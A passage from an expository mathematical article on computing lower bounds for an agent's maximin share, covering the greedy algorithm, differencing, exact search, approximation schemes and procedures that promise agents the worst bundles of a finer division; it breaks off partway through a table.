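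The MMS itself is almost equal to the proportional share here. There are 524,288 ways to divide 20 goods into two bundles, and some of them are very likely to be almost perfectly even. Lenstra and Shmoys report that the smallest possible difference between the bundles is almost surely at most a constant times m²/2^m. For 100 goods, m²/2^m is less than 10⁻²⁶. Nearly all of the gap between the greedy value and the proportional share is therefore the greedy algorithm's own error. (The differencing method, a rival algorithm, has a variant whose error shrinks much faster.)

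### How the small goods even out the bundles

Suppose two agents share 20 goods worth 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.64, 0.55, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.16, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.02, which could well be a uniform sample. The difference between the two bundles starts out large and then shrinks:

| Good placed | Difference between the bundles |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.93 | 0.04 |
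| 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.81 | 0.03 |
| … | … |
| 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 |

The final bundles are worth 4.96 and 4.91. Swapping the goods worth 0.97 and 0.64 for those worth 0.93 and 0.66 would make the bundles worth 4.94 and 4.93. No division can do better, because the total is 9.87. So the MMS is 4.93 and the greedy ratio is 99.6%.

If the difference was d before a good worth v joined the smaller bundle, it is afterwards either d − v or v − d, so it is at most the larger of d − v and v. Lenstra and Shmoys apply this repeatedly, starting from the last good. The final difference is at most the largest value of

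v(g) − (total value of the goods placed after g)

over all goods g. In the example, this is 0.02 for the last good, 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05 for the one before it, and 0.11 − 0.09 = 0.02 for the third from last. For every other good it is negative, because the later goods are together worth more. The final difference is therefore at most 0.05, which is exact here.

A large good can leave the bundles far apart in value, but the small goods that follow can close the gap if there are enough of them. In a uniform sample, the k-th smallest good is worth roughly k/m, and the goods below it are together worth roughly k²/(2m), which is more once k is larger than a handful. So only the last few goods can leave a difference, and each of them is worth a small multiple of 1/m.

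If the greedy algorithm takes the same 20 goods in ascending order, the bundles are worth 5.18 and 4.69. The largest good now comes last, so no later good can reduce the difference it creates. With uniform values, the expected difference in ascending order stays close to 1/2 however many goods there are.

### More than two agents

With more than two bundles, the theorems still concern the largest one, and the others need not share its excess equally. But if no bundle exceeds the average V/n by more than δ, the subtraction used earlier with Graham's theorem gives

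L ≥ V/n − (n − 1)δ.

The MMS is between L and V/n, so the greedy value is below it by at most (n − 1)δ.

Graham's theorem led to a poor bound because it allows δ to grow with the average. For random goods, δ tends to zero while the average grows, so multiplying δ by a fixed n − 1 weakens the bound only slightly.

We can bound δ much as in the case of two agents. Let g be the last good in the largest bundle, and let R be the total value of the goods placed after it. Della Croce and Scatamacchia apply Graham's inequality for H to only the goods up to and including g, which gives

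H − V/n ≤ v(g) − (v(g) + R)/n.

We can take δ to be the largest value of the right-hand side over all goods. A good affects δ only if the goods after it are together worth less than n − 1 times its value. With more agents, more small goods must follow a large one to fill the gaps in the other bundles.

Frenk and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *The asymptotic optimality of the LPT rule*, proved that H − T tends to zero under mild conditions, even for machines that run at different speeds. According to *Update on the Asymptotic Optimality of LPT*, by Benoit, Canon and colleagues, the distribution function must increase strictly near zero, so that arbitrarily small values are possible. H − T then converges almost surely if the mean is finite, and in expectation if the second moment is finite.

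The speed depends on how common small values are. Frenk and Rinnooy Kan (1986), in *The Rate of Convergence to Optimality of the LPT Rule*, consider values between 0 and 1 that are at most x with probability x^a, for some constant a > 0. The uniform distribution has a = 1, and a larger a makes small values rarer. They proved two bounds:

- Almost surely, H − T is at most a constant times (log log m / m)^(1/a) once m is large enough.
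- For every q > 0, the expected value of (H − T)^q is at most a constant times m^(−q/a).

The second bound with q = 1 gives an expected error of order m^(−1/a), which is also the typical size of the smallest good. Among 100 goods, the smallest is typically worth about 0.0001 if a = 1/2, about 0.01 if a = 1 and about 0.1 if a = 2. The extra factor in the first bound allows for occasional unlucky draws as we keep adding goods. It hardly matters in practice because log log m is less than 3 for a million goods. For uniform values, the paper credits Richard Karp with showing that the error cannot shrink faster than 1/m, so the rate in expectation is the best possible.

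The subtraction requires a bound on H − V/n. A bound on H − T is not generally enough, because one very valuable good can put T far above V/n. But the 1986 proofs bound the δ above, which measures the excess over V/n, so their rates also hold for MMS − L, with constants that depend on n.

Both bounds extend to other distributions if, for small x, the probability of a value below x is between two constant multiples of x^a. The proof of the second bound then also requires that very large values not be too common. Frenk and Rinnooy Kan suspected that this extra condition was unnecessary.

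Benoit and colleagues tested the rate in simulations with 10, 30 and 100 bundles, up to 1,000 goods, and a equal to 1/2, 1 and 2. Computing T for so many goods is hard, so they built instances with a known T. They placed random goods by list scheduling, added up to n − 1 more to make all the bundles equal in value, and shuffled the goods. In these instances V/n, T and the MMS are equal. The greedy algorithm's error followed the theoretical rate closely. They also tried placing the more valuable half of the goods first, without sorting either half. This was better than an arbitrary order, but the error did not seem to tend to zero.

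### A bound for one particular set of goods

An agent with one set of goods cannot use a theorem about what happens as m grows, but the same idea gives her a number. Let us say that a good is covered if the goods placed after it are together worth at least n − 1 times as much as it is. If γ is the value of the most valuable good that is not covered, then

L ≥ V/n − ((n − 1)/n) · γ.

The earlier bound has the same form, with the value of the largest good in place of γ. For two agents and goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the first three are covered, so γ is 5 and L is at least 12.5. The earlier bound gives 11, and the greedy value is 13.

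To prove the new bound, let s be the shortfall V/n − L, and let g be the last good in some bundle P other than the smallest. If g is covered, then R is at least (n − 1) · v(g). The inequality above for the largest bundle also holds for P, for the same reason, so P is worth at most V/n and exceeds L by at most s. If g is not covered, P exceeds L by at most v(g), which is at most γ.

Suppose k of these n − 1 bundles end with a good that is not covered. The n bundles together exceed nL by ns, so

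ns ≤ (n − 1 − k)s + kγ,

and hence s is at most kγ/(k + 1). Since k is at most n − 1, the bound follows.

It also gives a version for the smallest bundle of a theorem by Ibarra and Kim from 1977, which Lenstra and Shmoys include in their notes. The theorem concerns many goods of similar size and involves no randomness. Let π be the value of the most valuable good divided by that of the least valuable. If m is at least 2(n − 1)π, then

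H ≤ (1 + 2(n − 1)/m) · T.

Under the same condition, every good in the first half of the order is covered. At least m/2 goods come after it, each worth at least v₁/π, so together they are worth at least (n − 1)v₁. A good that is not covered must be in the second half, where at least m/2 goods are worth as much as it is or more. So γ is at most 2V/m, and therefore

L ≥ (1 − 2(n − 1)/m) · V/n.

If ten agents share 1,000 goods and the best good is worth at most 55 times as much as the worst, the greedy value is at least 98.2% of the proportional share. Ibarra and Kim's condition usually fails for values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, because the smallest of m values is only about 1/m, which makes π too large. The bound with γ doesn't need the condition, because a few nearly worthless goods at the end don't weaken it.

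### When random goods are a poor guide

In all these theorems, n stays fixed while m grows. When there are only a few goods per agent, there may not be enough small goods to even out the bundles. Suppose ten agents share goods worth 1, 2, …, 30, which are spaced like a typical uniform sample. The greedy algorithm first places the twenty largest goods, two in each bundle, so that every bundle is worth 41. The last ten goods, worth 10 down to 1, then go into different bundles, so the smallest bundle is worth 42. The MMS is 46, so the greedy ratio is 0.91.

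For goods worth 1, 2, …, m and ten agents, γ is 18 whenever m is at least 18. The bound on the shortfall is therefore always 16.2, but it becomes less important as the proportional share grows:

| Goods | Proportional share | Greedy value is at least | Fraction of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46.5 | 30.3 | 65% |
| 100 | 505 | 488.8 | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 50,050 | 50,033.8 | 99.97% |

With 30 goods, the worst-case guarantee of 29/38, or 76% of the MMS, is more useful.

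If no good can have a small value, the absolute error need not tend to zero as the number of goods grows. Suppose two agents share an odd number of goods, each worth 2 or 3 with equal probability. About half the time, there are an even number of 3s and an odd number of 2s. The greedy algorithm then divides the 3s evenly and gives one bundle an extra 2. An even division usually exists, because two 3s can balance three 2s. When it does, the greedy value is 1 below the MMS, however many goods there are. The relative error still tends to zero.

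In *Tight Bounds and Probabilistic Analysis of Two Heuristics for Parallel Processor Scheduling*, Loulou (1984) proved that H − T stays finite as m grows if the values are drawn independently from one distribution with a finite mean, whether or not small values are possible.

Having many goods doesn't bring the greedy value closer to the MMS if a few of them have nearly all the value, as when an estate consists of some houses and many trinkets. With five goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and 95 trinkets worth 0.01 in total, the greedy value for two agents is at most 5.01 and the MMS is at least 6, so the ratio is still close to 5/6. If the trinkets are instead worth 2 in total, the greedy algorithm adds them all to the less valuable bundle, and both bundles end up worth 7.

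Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extremely large values are not very rare, can also produce dominant goods. If the mean is infinite, the largest good can remain a substantial fraction of the total no matter how many goods there are. The proportional share may then be far above the MMS, so comparing L with the proportional share no longer shows that the error is small. The greedy value may still be accurate, because very valuable goods do not worsen the greedy ratio.

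Benoit and colleagues drew independent values from the running times in two logs of real computing jobs, one with 18,239 jobs and the other with 114,355. The times spanned several orders of magnitude, but the greedy algorithm's absolute error quickly came close to zero as the number of jobs grew, apparently faster than with the artificial distributions.

The values in an agent's report may not be independent either. If she has a fixed pool of W points to spread over the goods, giving more to one leaves less for the others. Benoit and colleagues study a model in which every ordered way of writing W as a sum of positive whole numbers is equally likely, so the number of goods is random too. They prove that the greedy algorithm makes the largest bundle as small as possible with probability at least 1 − c/W, for some constant c that depends on n. The algorithm also achieved this in all of about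 30,000 simulated cases.

The greedy value is usually exact in this model as well, because many goods are worth only one point. Before the algorithm places these goods, no bundle exceeds the smallest by more than v₁, so (n − 1)v₁ one-point goods are enough to make all the bundles equal. Placing the rest keeps the bundles within one point of each other. The smallest bundle is then worth V/n rounded down, which is the most possible when all values are whole numbers. With 1,000 points and ten agents, the largest good is typically worth about 10, so about 90 one-point goods are enough to equalize the bundles, and there are about 250.

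The error can be larger if every good must receive at least some minimum number of points, but Benoit and colleagues proved that H − T is at most that minimum with probability tending to 1. In their simulations with a minimum of 10, the largest bundle averaged 3.9 points above a lower bound on T and was never more than 9 points above it.

Other kinds of dependence remove the benefit of averaging altogether. If an agent's values are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, all multiplied by the same random factor, the greedy ratio for two agents is 5/6 in every draw.

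## How does the greedy value compare with slower methods?

An agent who suspects her greedy value is too low can divide the goods by another method and keep the higher of the two lower bounds. The table lists the main alternatives for m goods and n agents. Its second column gives the result for two agents and goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, where the MMS is 15.

| Method | Smaller bundle in the example | Guaranteed fraction of the MMS | Running time |
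|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of n goods | 13 | more than 1/n | about m log m |
| Greedy algorithm | 13 | (3n − 1)/(4n − 2) | about m log m |
| Differencing | 14 | 5/6 for two agents | about m log m for two agents |
| Exhaustive search with shortcuts | 15 | 1 | exponential in the worst case |
| Approximation scheme | at least 15(1 − ε) | 1 − ε | about m log n, times a huge constant |

### Handing out the goods in rounds

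The restricted version of the greedy algorithm, which gives every bundle one good per round, is never better than the original. Sorting both sets of bundles by value after each round and comparing them pair by pair does not prove this, because a greedy bundle can be worth less than its counterpart. For example, when one good worth 100 and a hundred goods worth 1 each are divided into two bundles, the more valuable bundle ends up worth 149 under the restricted version but 100 under the original.

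Walter's proof therefore makes an exception for greedy bundles that are already large enough. Let r be the value of the restricted version's smallest bundle after some round, and t the value of the last good in that round. Walter shows by induction that every greedy bundle worth less than r + t is worth at least as much as its counterpart. The smallest greedy bundle is then worth at least r, because every greedy bundle is worth either at least r + t or at least as much as its counterpart.

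Walter also ran experiments with two bundles and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The smaller bundle had the same value under both methods in about 75% of cases when the number of goods was even and 87.5% when it was odd, regardless of how many goods there were. He conjectures that these are the exact probabilities for four or more goods. We can confirm the 75% for four goods, because the results differ only if the best good is worth more than the next two together, which has a probability of exactly 1/4.

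The restricted version puts an equal number of goods in each bundle, which some problems in chip manufacturing require. But its smallest bundle is no better than the greedy value as a lower bound on the MMS.

### The differencing method

Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp proposed the differencing method in 1982. With two bundles, the method first decides only that two goods will go into different bundles, and determines later which good goes where. The greedy algorithm instead assigns each good to a bundle immediately.

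1. Write down the values of all the goods.
2. Replace the two largest numbers on the list with their difference.
3. Repeat step 2 until one number is left. This is the difference between the final bundles.
4. Go back through the steps in reverse to find the bundles. Wherever a difference a − b is in a bundle, put a in its place and b in the other bundle.

For the running example, the list develops like this:

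| List | Numbers to separate | Their difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 8 and 7 | 1 |
| 6, 5, 4, 1 | 6 and 5 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 4 and 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 |

Working backwards gives {8, 6} and {7, 5, 4}, worth 14 and 16. Like the greedy algorithm, differencing separates the 8 and the 7 in its first step, which rules out the best division. Once they are apart, the smaller bundle can be worth at most 14. Differencing reaches that value, but the greedy algorithm reaches only 13.

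The two methods have the same worst case for two bundles. Marchetti Spaccamela and Pelaggi (1987), in *Worst case analysis of two heuristics for the set partitioning problem*, recall that either method can produce a larger bundle worth up to 7/6 of its optimal value. With goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, both methods produce bundles worth 7 and 5 instead of the optimal 6 and 6.

Differencing also gives a smaller bundle worth at least 5/6 of the MMS. Let T again be the value of the larger bundle in the best division. Each bundle in that division has at most two goods worth more than T/3, so there are at most four such goods. If at some point no number on the list exceeds T/3, the final difference cannot exceed T/3, and the earlier calculation for the greedy algorithm gives 5/6. Otherwise, the list always contains a number above T/3. Checking the cases with one, two, three and four large goods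 shows that the method then returns a best division, as it does for goods worth 10, 1 and 1.

Marchetti Spaccamela and Pelaggi improved both methods by also running them with the two most valuable goods already in the same bundle. This lowers the worst-case factor for the larger bundle from 7/6 to 9/8 for the greedy algorithm and to 10/9 for differencing. In the running example, differencing's second run starts with the list 15, 6, 5 and 4 and ends with a difference of 0.

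#### Random values

The differencing method is much more accurate than greedy on random values. With two agents and m goods whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the greedy bundles is of order 1/m. The differencing method's expected error is of order m^(−c log m) for some positive constant c, which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m. Karmarkar and Karp conjectured that the error has this form, and Benjamin Yakir proved it for the expected error in 1996.

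For the earlier sample of 20 goods worth between 0.02 and 0.97, the greedy bundles had values of 4.96 and 4.91. Differencing gave bundles of 4.94 and 4.93, which is the best possible division.

Much of this accuracy comes from always taking the two largest numbers. A simpler variant sorts the list, then replaces the first two numbers with their difference, the next two with theirs, and so on through the list before sorting again. Its expected error is of order 1/m, no better than the greedy algorithm's.

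Even so, differencing does not always beat the greedy algorithm. Suppose two agents share goods worth 14, 11, 11, 9, 9, 7, 7, 4 and 2. The greedy algorithm finds a perfect division into {14, 9, 7, 7} and {11, 11, 9, 4, 2}, each worth 37. Differencing reduces the list to 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, its worst case, and ends with bundles worth 38 and 36. The methods are fast enough that an agent can run both.

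#### Changing one value, and adding agents

With two agents, raising an item's value never lowers the value of the smaller bundle under differencing, and the same is true of the greedy algorithm. Suppose one value rises by δ. If we sort the old and new lists and add up the distances between numbers in the same position, the sum is at most δ. Each step of differencing replaces the two largest numbers on each list with their difference and re-sorts, which cannot increase this sum. The final difference therefore rises by at most δ, while the total rises by exactly δ. Since the smaller bundle is worth (total − final difference)/2, its value cannot fall.

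With more than two agents, the method starts with one partial division for each good, in which one bundle contains that good and the others are empty. It then repeatedly merges the two partial divisions with the widest gaps between their largest and smallest bundles. Each merge joins the largest bundle of one division with the smallest of the other, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on.

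For three agents and goods worth 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1, the differencing method gives the same result as the greedy algorithm, with bundles worth 9, 10 and 11. The MMS is 10, because {5, 5}, {4, 3, 3} and {5, 4, 1} are worth 10 each. The differencing method's largest bundle is at most Graham's factor times the optimum, but with three or more bundles, a limit on the largest gives only a weak guarantee for the smallest. The greedy algorithm has an advantage here because it guarantees that the smallest bundle is worth more than three quarters of the MMS.

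### Searching beyond the greedy division

The complete greedy search starts with the greedy division and then goes back to try the placements that the greedy algorithm skipped. It treats the placements as a tree, with one level for each good and a branch for each bundle that the good could join. It explores the branch for the smallest bundle first.

With two bundles, several rules shorten the search:

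- If the bundles are equally valuable, try only one of them for the next good.
- If the remaining goods are together worth no more than the difference between the bundles, put them all in the smaller one.
- Put the last good only in the smaller bundle.
- Stop if the difference is 0, or if it is 1 and all values are whole numbers.

In the running example, the search finds the following divisions in order:

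| Division | Smaller bundle |
|---|---|
| {8, 5, 4}, {7, 6} | 13 |
| {8, 4}, {7, 6, 5} | 12 |
| {8, 6}, {7, 5, 4} | 14 |
| {8, 6, 5}, {7, 4} | 11 |
| {8, 7}, {6, 5, 4} | 15 |

The search stops after five of the 16 possible divisions. It could also skip the second and fourth. In the second, for example, the smaller bundle is worth 8 and only the item worth 4 is left to place, so that bundle cannot reach the 13 already found.

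An agent can stop this search at any time. Her best division so far gives a valid lower bound, which starts at the greedy value and can only rise. The search needs memory proportional to the number of goods, but the number of branches can grow like n^m.

Differencing also has a complete version. At each step it tries putting the two largest numbers in different bundles, which replaces them with their difference, and putting them in the same bundle, which replaces them with their sum. Richard Korf reported in the 1990s that this search could divide 40 goods with 15-digit values optimally between two bundles in about three hours, while the complete greedy search took about nine. For values with at most 12 significant digits, the differencing search could handle any number of goods in practice. With three bundles, the limit was about six digits.

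More goods do not necessarily make the search longer. If there are far more divisions than possible bundle values, a perfect or nearly perfect division probably exists, and the search can stop as soon as it finds one. When there are two agents, an agent who spreads 1,000 points over her goods can usually compute her exact MMS, because the values she reports have at most four digits.

### Proving that no better division exists

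When no division is perfectly even, a search can end early only if there is some other proof that its best division is optimal. Branch-and-bound algorithms use upper bounds for this. *Maximizing the minimum completion time on parallel machines* (Haouari and Jemmali, 2008) presents a branch-and-bound algorithm that maximizes the value of the least valuable bundle. It gets lower bounds from the greedy algorithm, from a version of it that chooses at random between the two most valuable remaining goods, and from a local search that repeatedly redivides the goods in two bundles.

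The simplest upper bound is the proportional share, and there are several ways to lower it.

The **truncated proportional share** limits how much one good can contribute. Removing very valuable goods along with one agent each, as before, lowers the proportional share to this value. *An Order-Optimal Square-Root Bound for Online Maximin Share Allocation with Known Types* (Zhou, 2026) defines it for n agents as the largest number y for which the goods are worth at least ny in total when each good counts for at most y. For three agents and goods worth 20, 3, 3, 3 and 3, it is 6, which equals the MMS.

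If every division has some bundle worth at least B, the other n − 1 bundles are together worth at most V − B, where V is the total value. The MMS is therefore at most (V − B)/(n − 1). In the same example, B is 20 and V is 32, so this bound is also 6.

Counting the goods can give an upper bound on the MMS. The earlier argument used this method to show that three agents with the five goods of the running example have an MMS of at most 8, which proves the greedy value of 8 exact without any search. More generally, we can work out the largest number of goods that the k bundles with the fewest goods can contain together. The MMS is then at most the MMS of k agents dividing that number of the most valuable goods.

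For two agents and goods worth 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4, half the total value gives an upper bound of 16 on the MMS. Checking which sums are possible lowers this bound to 15, the MMS, because no group of these goods is worth exactly 16. The greedy value is 14.

The last bound can make a large difference. If two agents share goods worth 100, 100, 100 and 1, the proportional share and the truncated proportional share are both 150.5, but the MMS is 101. The most valuable group worth no more than 150.5 is {100, 1}, so checking the possible sums lowers the upper bound to 101, which is also the greedy value.

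A later branch-and-bound algorithm also skips divisions that an exchange could make more even. For any two bundles, we can go through the goods in descending order of value and count how many each bundle has received. If the bundle with the more valuable first good never falls behind in this count, we can usually exchange some goods without reducing the smaller bundle's value. For example, {8, 6} and {7, 5} are worth 14 and 12, but exchanging the 6 and the 5 makes both worth 13. The algorithm therefore abandons a partial division if, for some pair, too few goods are left for the bundle with the less valuable first good to get ahead.

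### What the computational studies found

Haouari and Jemmali's algorithm had to search in only 166 of 2,050 random instances, because the upper and lower bounds already agreed in the other 92%. The goods' values came from uniform distributions on 1–100, 20–100 and 50–100, and from normal distributions with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 or 50. Instances with between two and three goods per bundle were the hardest for the algorithm.

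Tests of the later algorithm provide some direct evidence of how often the greedy value is exact. They included 250 new instances of the difficult sizes, from 10 goods in 3 bundles to 50 goods in 15, with the same five distributions. In 79 of them, the upper bounds proved the greedy division optimal before the algorithm tried any other way to find a better one. The greedy value may also have been exact in some of the other 171, because an upper bound that is too high can't prove that an optimal division is optimal. Since these sizes were chosen for their difficulty, 79 out of 250 probably understates how often the greedy value is exact in general.

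We can see how the number of goods per bundle affects the greedy value if ten agents share goods worth 1, 2, 3 and so on:

| Goods per agent | Greedy value | MMS | Greedy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 46 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 82 | 82 | 1 |
| 5 | 123 | 127 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 183 | 183 | 1 |
| 7 | 244 | 248 | 0.98 |

The greedy algorithm pairs large goods with small ones, so all the bundles are equal when each agent gets an even number of goods. When the number is odd, the last ten goods go into equal bundles and leave the smallest bundle 4 below the MMS. This shortfall stays the same, so it is a smaller fraction of the MMS when the bundles contain more goods or every good is worth more. For example, when ten agents share goods worth 51 to 80, the greedy value is 192 and the MMS is 196, so the ratio rises from 0.91 to 0.98.

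Solution times vary much more than the quality of the greedy value. Of the 250 difficult instances, 200 have at most 25 goods. Haouari and Jemmali's algorithm failed to solve two of these within its limit of 800 seconds, while the later algorithm solved all 200 quickly. For some groups of instances with 25 goods, the later algorithm's average time was thousands of times shorter, although the two algorithms ran on different computers. Haouari and Jemmali's algorithm generally did better on instances with 50 goods and 15 bundles.

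The later algorithm was also tested on 780 standard benchmark instances, with a limit of ten minutes for each. It solved 347 of the 390 uniform instances and 273 of the 390 non-uniform ones. Nearly all the unsolved instances had 50 or 100 goods, with between two and ten goods per bundle. For some non-uniform instances, the best upper and lower bounds were still 24% apart before the search began. An agent with 100 goods may therefore be unable to compute her exact MMS, although the greedy algorithm would give her a lower bound almost instantly.

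### Any accuracy, in polynomial time

Before 1997, every known polynomial-time algorithm for this problem had a worst-case ratio bounded away from 1. Woeginger's approximation scheme comes within any chosen fraction ε of the MMS in time proportional to c(ε) · m log n, where c(ε) depends only on ε. For a fixed ε, the running time therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of goods.

Alon and colleagues later gave a general scheme that also covers this problem and whose running time is linear in m. It works in four steps:

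1. Remove each good worth at least the average bundle, along with one bundle, until no such good is left. Let A be the new average.
2. Choose a whole number λ. Round every good worth more than A/λ up to a multiple of A/λ², and replace all the smaller goods with equal packages worth A/λ.
3. Find a best division of the rounded goods and packages.
4. Put the original goods back in place of the rounded ones, and fill the space of the packages with the actual small goods.

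Step 3 is feasible in theory because few different values remain. Some best division has at most 2λ goods or packages in each bundle, so there are at most λ^(4λ) different types of bundle to consider, however many goods and agents there are. An integer program, which optimizes over whole-number variables, then finds how many bundles of each type to use.

The scheme needs a large λ to give a good guarantee, but the limit on the number of bundle types grows rapidly with λ. Suppose A is 100 and λ is 10. The scheme rounds goods worth more than 10 up to whole numbers and combines the rest into packages worth 10. By Alon and colleagues' estimate, a bundle worth 100 after rounding may be worth only about 71 with the original goods, which is below the greedy algorithm's guarantee. Even with this small λ, the limit on the number of bundle types is 10⁴⁰. Guaranteeing 90% of the MMS with the constants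 in their proof requires a λ of 150, which gives a limit with more than 1,300 digits.

The chore-division method in Huang and Lu's *An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores* (2019) gives every agent at most 11/9 of her MMS if the exact shares are known. An approximation scheme can supply the shares with a small error, which weakens the guarantee slightly. A guarantee of 5/4 allows an error of one part in 44, but Huang and Lu calculate that even this could take the best scheme then available more than 2^39000 steps. They therefore designed a faster algorithm that uses simple lower bounds instead.

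A better scheme could help only so much. Alon and colleagues note that if its running time were polynomial in both 1/ε and the number of goods, P would equal NP. In 2014, Chen, Jansen and Zhang derived stronger limits for minimizing the largest bundle, both for a fixed number of bundles and for any number. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of that hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The 2014 limits therefore no longer have support, but the refutation does not itself provide a faster scheme.

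Woeginger's scheme is still useful in theory because it shows that computing the MMS is hard only when the exact value is required. Zhou cites it for this purpose in a November 2026 paper on agents who arrive one at a time and must receive their goods immediately. The paper's main algorithm measures each agent's bundle against her truncated proportional share instead of running the scheme. This share is at least her MMS and can be computed with little more than a sort.

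## What can a fair-division procedure do with the bound?

A fair-division procedure can use an agent's greedy value L to check an allocation that somebody has proposed, or to decide how much to promise her before it hands out any goods. A check also needs an upper bound on her MMS. The worst-case theorem provides one, because L is always at least (3n − 1)/(4n − 2) of the MMS:

L ≤ MMS ≤ L · (4n − 2)/(3n − 1).

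The right-hand side is less than 4L/3 for every n. The proportional share V/n is another upper bound, and either bound can be smaller. We write U for the smallest upper bound the agent has.

### Checking an allocation

Suppose an agent receives a bundle worth b to her.

- If b is less than L, she got less than her MMS. The greedy division proves it, because all n of its bundles are worth more to her than what she received.
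- If b is at least U, she got her MMS.
- If b is at least L but less than U, the test cannot decide. She still knows that she has at least b/U of her MMS.

Suppose the running example gains a third agent and a good worth 30, so that the goods are worth 30, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The greedy algorithm leaves the 30 alone in its bundle and divides the rest as before, so L is 13. The proportional share gives an upper bound of 20 on the MMS, and the greedy value gives a tighter one of 13 · 10/8 = 16.25. An agent who gets {7, 5}, worth 12, can therefore prove that she has less than her MMS, and one who gets {8, 5, 4}, worth 17, has at least her MMS. The test is inconclusive for an agent who gets {8, 7}, worth 15, although that is exactly her MMS.

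The truncated proportional share, in which no good counts for more than the share itself, decides this case. One can compute it as the smallest of the numbers

(V − value of the k best goods)/(n − k), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

In the example these are 60/3 = 20, 30/2 = 15 and 22/1 = 22, so the truncated share is 15 and {8, 7} passes. The bundle {8, 6}, worth 14, remains undecided. It is one unit short of the agent's MMS, but she can conclude only that it is worth at least 14/15 of her MMS.

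*Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) uses a capping argument to show that the truncated share is an upper bound on the MMS. If each good's value is capped at the MMS, every bundle in a best division is still worth at least the MMS, because a bundle with a capped good gets that much from the good alone and the other bundles keep their full value. The capped goods are therefore worth at least n times the MMS in total. The truncated share is the largest cap y at which the goods are still worth at least ny in total, so the MMS cannot exceed it.

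The truncated share can be a poor upper bound on the MMS when there are few goods and their values are similar. If two agents share three goods worth 10 each, the truncated share is 15, whereas the worst-case theorem gives an upper bound of 12 from the greedy value of 10. In general, the truncated share is at most (2 − 1/n)L. The earlier proof that L is more than half of the MMS also shows this, because it used only the total value of the goods that remain after some removals. With 2n − 1 equal goods, the truncated share is exactly (2 − 1/n)L, and the worst-case theorem gives a better bound.

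With many goods of random value, the undecided range almost disappears, because L is then very close to the proportional share.

### Promising the worst bundles of a finer division

When agents value the goods differently, there may be no allocation that gives everyone her MMS, so a lower bound on each agent's MMS does not settle what a procedure can guarantee. One way to get a guarantee that can always be met is to have each agent divide the goods into more bundles than there are agents. An agent's ℓ-out-of-d MMS is the most value she can guarantee herself by dividing the goods into d bundles and receiving the ℓ worst. The ordinary MMS is the case ℓ = 1 and d = n, where n is the number of agents. A larger d lowers the value, and a larger ℓ raises it.

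Hosseini and colleagues prefer such promises to a fixed fraction of the MMS because they depend only on how an agent ranks bundles. Suppose three agents share four goods that one of them values at 30, 39, 40 and 41. Her MMS is 40, so the good worth 30 gives her exactly three quarters of it. If she raises the 40 even slightly, the good worth 30 falls below three quarters of her MMS, although its own value hasn't changed. Her 1-out-of-4 MMS is the value of her least valuable good, so the good worth 30 meets it either way.

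They proved that every agent can receive her ℓ-out-of-d MMS at the same time when d = ⌊(ℓ + ½)n⌋, for any ℓ. Four agents can each have the worst bundle out of 6, the two worst out of 10 or the three worst out of 14. The proof is a procedure:

1. Each agent divides the goods into d bundles. The total value of her ℓ worst bundles is her threshold.
2. The procedure replaces the goods by ranks. Rank 1 stands for each agent's best good, rank 2 for her second best, and so on, which makes the problem an ordered instance. At the end, the agents pick real goods in the order of the ranks they hold, and each gets at least as much as her ranks were worth.
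3. One agent divides the remaining goods into as many bundles as there are agents left, each worth at least her threshold to her.
4. The others mark the bundles that meet their own thresholds. The procedure then hands out one or more bundles to agents who accept them, and it chooses these so that nobody still waiting would have accepted any of them.
5. If any agents are left, return to step 3.

Step 3 can fail if the earlier bundles contain the wrong goods. Suppose four agents share ten goods, and one agent values five of them at 0.9 each and the other five at 0.1 each. Her threshold is 1, which is her 1-out-of-5 MMS. If another agent first takes all five small goods, worth only 0.5 to her, she cannot make three bundles worth 1 from the five large goods, since each bundle would need two. *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (2019) shows that, without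 further rules, the procedure works for ℓ = 1 only when d is at least 2n − 2.

Hosseini and colleagues therefore require every bundle in step 3 to contain exactly one of the n best goods, one of the next n, and so on through ℓ groups. In the example, the only bundle that satisfies this rule and is worth less than her threshold is a single good worth 0.9. Removing it leaves her the small goods.

The case ℓ = 1 shows where the extra half comes from. An agent can scale down the values within each of her d bundles until every bundle is worth exactly her threshold, which we call 1. The goods are then worth d ≥ (3n − 1)/2 in total. She starts each new bundle with one of the n best goods and adds others until it is worth at least 1. If no added good is worth more than ½, no bundle ends above 3/2. After n − 1 bundles, at least (3n − 1)/2 − 3(n − 1)/2 = 1 remains, which is enough for the last one.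 Bundles that went to others before her turn were worth less than 1 to her, so they leave her with even more. When more than n goods are worth over ½, some bundles exceed 1 by more than ½, and the proof builds equally many that exceed 1 by less than ½.

### Greedy thresholds

The only slow part of the procedure is finding the best division into d bundles, which is NP-hard. But the proof works with any division into d bundles, and the procedure then guarantees the agent the total value of the ℓ worst bundles in that division. An agent can therefore run the greedy algorithm with d bundles instead of n and add up the values of the ℓ worst.

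Suppose four agents share 20 goods, which one of them values at 1, 2, …, 20. Her proportional share is 52.5 and her MMS is 52. Her threshold depends on ℓ as follows:

| ℓ | Bundles (d) | Sum of the ℓ smallest greedy bundles | Fraction of the proportional share | Highest possible fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34 | 65% | 67% |
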